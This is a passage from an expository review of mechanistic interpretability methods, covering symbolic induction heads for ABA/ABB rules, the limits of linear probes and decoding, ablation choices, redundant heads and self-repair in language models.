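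*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, which replicates and extends the study in three smaller models, tests this more directly. It gives each model a prompt with one ABA example and replaces the outputs of the symbolic induction heads with those from a run with ten. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 60 to 83 percent, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy rose from 17 percent to 71 percent with shared tokens and 54 percent without them. In Qwen 3-4B, it rose from 27 percent to 83 percent with shared tokens and 56 percent without them. So the heads' outputs carry the rule to new tokens in all three models, but in Gemma and Qwen the effect depends partly on the tokens.

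### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues next removed heads to test whether the model needs them. They ranked all 5,120 heads by their scores for one stage and ablated them cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring. After each step, they measured the probability the model gave the correct answer. In a control run, they replaced each of these heads with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. The final version adds a second control, in which they removed heads at random.

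For all three types, the probability fell quickly to zero when they removed the high-scoring heads. In the control runs, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. The same-layer control is important because damage to an early layer may disrupt everything after it, whichever heads are missing. This control removed the same number of heads from the same layers, so the difference must come from which heads were removed.

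The control that uses the lowest-scoring heads in a layer has a weakness. Some heads have negative scores, meaning that they push against the predicted answer, so the lowest-scoring heads may oppose the effect rather than be irrelevant to it. The random control doesn't have this problem, and it gave the same result. The test used only 40 prompts, but with differences this large the small sample probably matters little.

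Yang and colleagues conclude that all three types of head are "both sufficient and necessary" for the task. The ablations support necessity only for each type as a group, since removing enough of the top-ranked heads of any one type makes the model fail. They don't establish that the model needs any particular head. Because the researchers measured the damage only on this task, the ablations also don't establish that these heads matter more for ABA rules than for other text.

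Yang and colleagues call the heads sufficient because, in their patching experiments, changing the heads' outputs alters the model's responses in a predictable way. Most readers would take "sufficient" to mean something stronger, for instance that the heads can produce the right answer when the model would otherwise fail. In these experiments, the rest of the model was running normally on a prompt that already contained two examples, and the scores for single heads were small.

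*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* comes closer to this stronger standard. In one experiment, Wessel, the study's author, gave Gemma 2-2B prompts like "ks ixe" with no examples of a rule to follow. The model repeated the first item only 1 percent of the time. Wessel then copied in the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a run with ten ABA examples and the same last two items, and the model repeated the first item 56 percent of the time. When the outputs came from a run with ABB examples, it repeated the second item 73 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. Copying the same number of heads from outside the circuit had almost no effect.

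Both runs ended with the same two items, so copying the retrieval heads could have copied the answer itself. Copying them alone produced the ABA answer 18 percent of the time and the ABB answer 43 percent of the time. The combined effect is therefore more than a copied answer, though copying could explain a good part of it for ABB. The symbol abstraction heads are not involved in this experiment because they act on complete examples and the prompt has none.

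### Ordinary induction heads and function vectors

Yang and colleagues tested whether symbolic induction heads are just ordinary induction heads. They gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and scored each head by how strongly it attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. Across all heads, this score correlated at only 0.11 with the score for symbolic induction (0.13 in the first version). They conclude that separate sets of heads perform the two kinds of induction.

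Ordinary induction heads may still matter for rules like ABA, even though the low correlation suggests that the two types are mostly different heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) ablated a small share of the ordinary induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32 percent, to near chance.

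Their tasks and models differ from those in the main study, but both results could hold for the same model. The paired prompts detect only components whose output differs between the two prompts in a pair. A head that does the same work under ABA and ABB scores near zero, even if the model depends on it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* notes this limit in its own use of the method. It suggests that components missed this way explain why patching all three stages raised Gemma 2-2B's one-example accuracy to 88 percent, while the model reached 99 percent with ten examples in its prompt.

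Yang and colleagues also compared symbolic induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors, which are sums of head outputs that can make a model perform a task. The correlation was 0.86 (0.82 in the first version), and they conclude that these are essentially the same heads. This usefully links two lines of research, but it is not quite independent confirmation, because both scores are high for heads that bring information about the rule to the last position. To score heads for function vectors, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples to remove the rule, then patch in a head's average output from intact prompts and measure how far this restores the right answer. At the third items of the examples, function-vector scores correlated with those for symbol abstraction (0.47) but hardly at all with those for symbolic induction (0.06). Yang and colleagues suggest that symbol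 abstraction heads work out the task for each example and symbolic induction heads combine the results.

### Other models and other relations

The first version covered one model and two rules, while the final version tests 13 models. All nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect with ten examples, and all had heads of each type in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the heads are responsible for the ability. They suggest that such heads may emerge only in models with enough parameters or training data. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has about 2 billion, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

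The GPT-2 results also raise a difficulty for the account. These models had heads that passed the test for symbolic induction, but in the proposed procedure such heads use the output of symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 may perform symbol abstraction too weakly for the test to detect, or with components other than attention heads. If neither is true, a head can pass the test for symbolic induction without performing symbolic induction.

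Yang and colleagues also applied the method to two other tasks in Llama-3.1 70B. One used letter strings in which the last letter moves forward by one or the first letter moves back by one. The model solved 99 percent of the forward problems and 82 percent of the backward ones. The other task used pairs of words. After "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", the model should complete "energetic :" with an opposite, such as "idle". After "impoverished : poor" and "courageous : brave", it should complete "lazy :" with a synonym, which can also be "idle". This keeps the answer the same while the relation changes, as in the abstract condition. The model preferred the correct word to the one the other relation would give in 88 percent of the opposite problems and 77 percent of the synonym problems.

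In both tasks, patching again showed effects in early, middle and later layers, in the same order as before, but often in different heads. For ABA and ABB, the heads' symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.54, so the two rules share many heads. For opposites and synonyms the correlation was −0.63, so heads that scored high for one relation tended to score low for the other. Gemma 2-2B showed a similar mixture in the replication. The same two heads led the symbolic induction and retrieval stages for both identity rules and letter strings, but the symbol abstraction stage used different heads for each.

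Retrieval also has to mean something different in these tasks, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt for a head to copy, as it is under ABA. The prompt doesn't contain the word "idle", and most letter-string problems don't contain the letter that the model has to produce. For letter strings, Yang and colleagues found that MLP layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. They infer that the model first retrieves a letter from the unfinished example and then uses MLP layers to change it into the next or previous one. If so, the three types of head choose the relation and find the item it applies to, while other components apply it.

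## Does finding a relation in the activations show that the model uses it?

Yang and colleagues' classifier could identify roles from the heads' outputs, so the outputs contain this information. But the classifier isn't part of Llama, and its success doesn't establish that Llama's later layers use the information. The same limitation applies to every method of reading a relation out of activations.

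### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many labelled inputs and records the activation h at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(Ah + b) gives the correct label a high probability, leaving the model unchanged. High accuracy on new inputs means that weighted sums of the numbers in h are enough to tell the labels apart.

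Lee and colleagues trained probes on their story analogies. Each input combined a source story with either the analogous story or the distractor, and the probe predicted which from one attention head's output at the last token. In layers 20 to 30, the probes averaged 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model develops a representation of analogical structure in these layers.

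The distractors reuse nouns from the source story and the analogous stories mostly don't, so a probe that detected only repeated nouns could tell them apart well. Ruling this out would require some analogous stories that share the source's nouns and some distractors that don't.

### Decoding into words

A probe can only choose from a fixed list of labels. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by getting a language model to describe an activation in words. Lee and colleagues used the method to look for "author of" in the activation at "Jane Austen". They copied that activation from the analogy and put it in place of "x" in a second prompt, which gave three examples like "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x". They counted the relation as decoded if the model continued with "author of".

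A high score means that the model can often produce the relation from the activation, the second prompt and the computation that follows the insertion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that this later computation can add information that the activation did not contain. The risk is serious here because the second prompt mentions *Persuasion*. If the activation only identified Jane Austen, the model could still derive her relation to the book after the insertion. Lee and colleagues' decoding of the relation from "1984" raises the same problem because their prompt contained "George Orwell".

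Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much such descriptions depend on the activations, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Patchscopes answered 38 percent correctly on average. The same model answered 64 percent correctly when given the original text and the question but no activations. A correct description on a test like this is therefore weak evidence about what the activation contains.

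As a control for the Austen example, researchers could take the activation for "Jane Austen" from a sentence that doesn't mention *Persuasion* and insert it into the same second prompt. If the model produced "author of" just as often, the decoding would not show that the model had extracted the relation while processing the analogy.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis requires no training and no second prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used it to find attention heads that represent a relation in the same way across prompt formats. They wrote 50 prompts for each of seven relations, such as "opposite of" and "causes", in each of three formats, which makes 1,050 prompts. For each head, they then did the following:

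1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table that has a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.

A high correlation means that the head's outputs tend to be more similar for two prompts about opposites than for a prompt about opposites and a prompt about causes, even when the formats differ.

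A low correlation is harder to interpret. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and did so perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50 percent of the variation in the activations and the complex one only about 5 percent. Similarity analysis would mostly pick up the simple feature, although the network computes both.

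One of Lampinen and colleagues' examples of a complex feature is XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ. The relation in ABA is sameness, the opposite of XOR. A model could rely on sameness even if that relation had little effect on the overall similarity between activations.

### Why a probe can succeed on information the model ignores

A probe's accuracy sometimes comes from what the probe itself learns in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label.

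| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The linear and neural network probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the neural network probe can memorise almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different layers of ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

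*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unrealistic comparison. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same label in every sentence. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorises words, which is only one way for a probe to go wrong. Researchers studying relations can guard against memorisation more directly by testing the probe on items missing from its training data, as Yang and colleagues did.

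A model may also carry information that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of other sentences from one such model's activations with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent for a model trained on mixed tenses.

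Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of model with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 84 to 60 percent. Transformers probably carry a lot of unused information too, since old content stays in the residual stream.

Similar gaps appear for relations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies relations between a concept and the broader one above it. Researchers could decode these relations linearly from all four models they tested. But when they used the decoded directions to change the models' word predictions, the effect varied widely and was often weak in Qwen3 14B.

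### Removing what the probe found

A control task can show that the information is in the activations and not just in the probe. Researchers can test whether the model uses that information by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting any directions can make the predictions worse, so for comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions.

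| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes easily detected the starts of phrases, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues removed it just before the output, so BERT may still use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the removal worsened predictions.

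The last row shows why random removal matters. The drop from 94 to 7 percent is not strong evidence on its own that BERT needs grammatical relations, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive.

Many researchers use a quicker method and delete only the single direction w that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains the problem with a toy example. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y perfectly. The deletion makes the model's performance collapse if the model also reads the first copy, and has no effect if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was still available in the second copy.

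The same thing happened in the small models that Jiang tested. After the deletion, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original. When Jiang kept deleting directions until linear probes failed, the relative accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 0.71 and 0.89. Deleting random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. A researcher who deleted only one direction and saw little change could have wrongly concluded that these models ignored the information.

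*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared repeated deletion with two newer removal methods. In two of three cases, repeated deletion did less damage than random deletion, so those results gave no evidence that the model used the property. Mean projection and LEACE removed information more precisely and did not have this problem. All these methods target information that a linear probe can read, so a model could still use a copy stored in a more complicated form.

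### Sorting the evidence on analogies

Lee and colleagues used both correlational and causal experiments to study their analogies. In the correlational experiments, they read the activations without intervening on the model. In the causal experiments, they changed the prompt or the computation and measured the effect on the answer.

| Experiment | Result | Kind of evidence | Another possible explanation |
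|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on pairs of stories | 82.9 percent accuracy on average in layers 20–30 | Correlational | The probe detects repeated nouns |
| Decode the relation into words | Less often successful when the model fails the analogy | Correlational | The second prompt helps, and the failed analogies may involve harder pairs |
| Block attention to the second and third entities | Worse answers, mainly in middle and upper layers | Causal | Blocking removes everything the final position would get from those words |
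| Replace the first pair | Corrects up to 38.4 percent of failures | Causal, but changes the prompt | Any change of wording might correct some failures |
| Copy the second entity's activation into "as" | Corrects up to 38.1 percent of the remaining failures | Causal | The copy also contains facts about the entity |

Lee and colleagues found that ordinary facts about each entity were about as easy to decode in analogies the model got wrong as in those it got right, but the relation was harder to decode in the ones it got wrong. We would expect this if many failures occur because the model did not extract the relation. However, the comparison is between different analogies, and an obscure relation could make both the analogy harder to solve and the relation harder to recover with the decoding prompt.

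Lee and colleagues report another correlation that avoids the problem with repeated nouns. For each pair of stories, they looked for tokens whose activations were each other's closest match, such as "house" in one story and "lungs" in the other. When the model answered correctly, the source story had more of these mutual matches with the analogous story than with the distractor. Shared nouns can't explain this result because they would favour the distractor. When the model failed, the distractor had more matches in most layers. Nobody altered the matches to see whether the model's choice changed, so they may help the model choose, or they may be a by-product of the process that does.

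The causal results also have limits. Lee and colleagues tested the words' importance by blocking attention across about a fifth of the model's layers at a time, which locates the effect only roughly. They replaced first pairs for only three relations ("author of", "composer of" and "official language of"). A useful control would swap in a pair from another analogy that the model had got wrong. If that corrected nearly as many answers, the quality of the new pair would not explain the improvement.

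The 38.1 percent figure is for the best combination of layers in Gemma-7B. That model has 28 layers, so there were 784 combinations to choose from, and the best of so many will look better than it would on new analogies. Still, the experiment shows that moving the information changes the answer, which reading activations can't show.

### A direct comparison of presence and use

The attention heads that represent a relation most clearly are not necessarily the ones that affect the answer. Opiełka and colleagues listed the top 20 heads by each criterion, and the two lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model.

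Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested the effect of removing heads chosen in these different ways. They used 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight patterns. One pattern was AAABAAA followed by B, so "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should continue with "risk". Each prompt included three solved examples of the same pattern, and the model had to answer immediately.

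Pinier and colleagues gave every head three scores:

- **Causal effect:** how much the head's normal output would raise the probability of the right answer in a prompt whose pattern they had destroyed. For most models, they estimated this with a faster approximation to patching.
- **Concept representation:** how consistently the head represents the same pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They measured this with similarity analysis.
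- **Similarity to human EEG:** how well the head's similarities between the eight patterns match those in electrical activity recorded from the scalps of people doing the same task.

They then removed heads in order of each score by setting their outputs to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the largest extra drop, averaged over the 17 models.

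| Heads ranked by | Peak loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept representation | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Heads that represent the pattern tend to matter. Removing them did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, but the peak damage was only about half as high as for heads chosen by causal effect, and reaching it required removing more heads. The causal ranking had an advantage because it already measured an effect on the answer. But Pinier and colleagues calculated it from open-ended questions and tested the removals on multiple-choice ones, so the result was not guaranteed. The random heads did not come from the same layers as the ranked ones, so some of the differences may be due to which layers the heads are in.

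What a head attends to can be just as misleading. Some heads attended mainly to the item that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In five of the eight patterns, this item is also the answer, which makes these "novelty heads" look important. But removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 percent.

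Other heads attended to the repeated items. Pinier and colleagues suspected that these "repetition heads" help build the representation of the pattern, so they removed 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 percent, but a classifier could still identify the pattern on every trial from the outputs of later heads. The classifier's accuracy might stay at 100 percent even if the representation deteriorated slightly, but a similarity score for the same later heads also showed no loss. The removed heads must have helped in some way that this representation doesn't capture.

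As a control, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads from similar layers. Accuracy fell by 15 points, though the classifier still identified every pattern. The 5.5-point drop from removing repetition heads therefore doesn't show that those heads are especially important.

The classifier was also perfect before any heads were removed, when the model got almost 30 percent of the questions wrong. Some of those errors may come from the multiple-choice format, since the model got about 90 percent of open-ended questions right. But on many trials the pattern was available in the activations and the model still answered incorrectly.

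### What presence contributes

Finding a relation in the activations helps researchers decide where to intervene. A large model has thousands of heads and many possible combinations of layers and positions, so even an imperfect guide is useful. Lee and colleagues, for example, found the relation at the second entity before they tried copying that entity's activation into "as".

But the best place to read information may not be the best place to intervene. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the point where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The direction may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke down the activations behind a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features. Removing features that mattered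 to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

If the activation at the second entity contains the relation, copying it into another analogy should change the answer to fit that relation. In the prompt "Unforgiven is to Clint Eastwood as Jaws is to", the relation is "director of" and the answer is Steven Spielberg. Eastwood also composed the music for *Grace Is Gone*, which someone else directed. A researcher could copy the activation at "Clint Eastwood" from a prompt about that film into the *Jaws* prompt. The name is the same in both prompts, so the answer should stay the same if the activation carries only Eastwood's identity, but change to John Williams if it carries the relation and the model knows these facts.

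## How is it shown that a component is necessary?

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the component is removed. Copying an activation into another prompt can show that it affects the answer, but not that it is necessary. A claim of necessity applies to a particular set of inputs, way of answering and method of removal. For example, a model might need a certain head to complete ABA patterns immediately, but not when it writes out its reasoning first, because it can then get the relation from the written text.

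### Ways to remove a component

Removing an attention head always means replacing its output with something else, even if only with zeros. In the table, a(x) is the head's output on prompt x, and x′ is another prompt.

| Method | What replaces a(x) | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything the head adds |
| Mean ablation | μ, the average of a(x′) over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies within the reference set |
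| Resample ablation | a(x′) for a single other prompt | Information about x, with information about x′ in its place |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that harms performance least | Information about x, with as little other disruption as possible |

Attention knockout is more selective. It sets the attention weight A[i, j] to 0, so that the head can't move information from position j to position i but otherwise works as before. Lee and colleagues used it to block the final position from attending to "1984". A milder version in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) sets A[i, j] = 1/(i + 1) for every position j from 0 to i. The head still moves information, but it gives each of these positions equal weight.

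Zero may seem the natural choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output is the sum of its mean output μ and a deviation δ(x) that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If later layers rely on μ, zero ablation can make the answer wrong even when the head carries no information about the relation.

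Mean ablation has the opposite problem, because the average can preserve the information that the researcher wants to remove. Suppose we average a symbolic induction head's output over ABA prompts. Those prompts all call for role A, so the average still contains role A, and the head will look unnecessary. The prompts we average over therefore have to include both ABA and ABB. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) took a similar precaution in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied sentences in which one name appears twice, and averaged over sentences with three different names so that the average would not contain information about the repetition.

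The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in accuracy from the two methods. The drops correlated at 0.99 or higher in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, where the average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.54 for GPT-2, the model in which researchers worked out many of the best-known circuits.

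The choice between zero and mean ablation can also change the conclusion. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 whether the researchers removed a set of "reasoning heads" or a set of "base heads". By that measure, the reasoning heads matter no more than the base heads. The study relies on zero ablation instead, and treats a large effect only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a circuit needed more components to perform well under zero ablation of everything outside it than under mean ablation.

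Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far a replacement value is from neutral. They studied neurons that help four models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the statement is true. For a replacement value v, they define the dose as

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the signal, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other prompt.

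Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Its signal is the difference from the midpoint, 5, and the dose is the multiple of that signal that remains after an intervention. Replacing the activation with 5 removes the signal, so the dose is 0. Replacing it with 0 gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, which is a strong signal that the statement is false. On the false statement the dose is +5, so the neuron's normal signal becomes five times stronger instead of being removed. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair of prompts.

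*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No constant contains information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another constant must come from giving the later layers misleading input. If the model fails even with the best constant, it needed information that the component normally supplies.

### When either of two heads is enough

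Even a perfect method of removal can miss a component if another one does the same job. Suppose two heads, H1 and H2, can each carry role A to the last position of an ABA prompt, where chance accuracy is 50 percent. The numbers here are invented:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| H1 | 95% |
| H2 | 95% |
| H1 and H2 | 50% |

If a model needs at least one of two heads but can work with either, the pair is necessary although neither head is. A researcher who removes only one head at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

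*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that attend to words settling the meaning of an ambiguous word. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage to that layer's representations than removing either one. By the end of training, removing one particular head did almost as much damage as removing both. Redundancy between heads can therefore change as a model trains.

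Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which components can combine. In an AND gate, the next component needs both inputs. In an OR gate, either is enough, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add up. Chen and colleagues built each gate in a toy transformer with two heads, which gave these outputs:

| Gate | Both heads present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
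|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising. They start from a normal run, replace activations with values from an altered prompt, and keep the components whose replacement changes the output. As the table shows, removing one head changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not that of the OR gate. Denoising starts with both heads removed and restores one. It detects the OR gate, because one head is enough to restore the full output, but it misses the AND gate.

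Chen and colleagues tried three standard search methods on the toy model. ACDC tests the connections in order and discards each one whose removal makes little difference. In the OR gate, it discards the first head it tests and keeps the other. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, but it also finds only one of the two heads, and which one depends on its starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, so it misses both heads.

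Chen and colleagues then searched GPT-2 small with noising and denoising together. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. On Wang and colleagues' task with names, the connections in an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as we would expect of interchangeable parts, while those in an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues also removed whole circuits from the model, on this task and two others. Removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the standard searches had left out components that the model could use.

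The labels are less reliable. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will be labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues had to assume that the two searches should return equal numbers. They also checked that removing a single OR connection has little effect, but this adds little evidence for the labels, because a connection is labelled OR only if noising did not return it, which tends to happen when removing it has little effect.

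### Self-repair

In the invented example, H2 does the same thing whether or not H1 is present. In a real model, removing one component changes the residual stream, which changes the outputs of later components. When these changes make up for part of the removed component's effect, researchers call it self-repair.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that when some attention heads are removed, others can take over their work. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads now supplied the name. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique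 that switches off parts of a network at random.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain it. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

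For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

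Newer work measures the responses separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the same task and accounted for the result as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the harm, the fall in the gap between the two names' logits, and D is what the removed heads had directly contributed to that gap. R is the part of the gap restored because heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. B is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute, and N is a correction for the final normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other components.

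They also removed a similar contribution from Pythia models of different sizes and compared the results. To see how much the heads' responses to the removal mattered, they repeated it while holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Harm | Harm with the responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
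| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models here, the harm is negative, meaning that the models favour the correct name slightly more after the heads are removed. Judged by an ordinary ablation, those heads would seem useless or even harmful. When the responses are blocked, removing the same heads reduces this preference by about as much as the heads had contributed to it.

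The larger models repaired less of the damage. If this holds generally, ablations will be easier to interpret in large models, but Gupta and colleagues tested only one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters. Larger models may be harder to study in another way, because covering 90 percent of the heads' positive response took one head in Pythia-1B and 34 in Pythia-12B.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find backups. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in any test that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice:

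score(u) = effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u alone

S is the set of components already known, here the three name movers. The method ranked a backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the result depended specifically on the name movers, Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40 percent.

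Removing the name movers cut the gap between the names from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

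It is tempting to think of backups as spare parts that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are doing their usual work all along. They varied the dose gradually and found that the contribution of a later component r roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

When γ is negative, r opposes the upstream signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

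This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the backups already contributed 0.57 logits before any removal and gradually contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers. But it changes how we should interpret an answer that survives an ablation. The model may have a second way to produce the answer, or removing the component may also have weakened something that was suppressing it. Ahmad and colleagues tested the line on only two tasks, and it held only for doses between −1 and 1.

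### Complete and minimal circuits

A circuit can produce the right answers by itself and still omit backup components, which the model would use if others failed. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two criteria in addition to faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit run alone reproduces the full model's output. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K a set of components within the circuit. F(C) is the average gap between the two names' logits when only C is active and every other component's output is replaced by its average.

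A circuit is complete if it responds to damage as the full model does. The following difference should be small for every choice of K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

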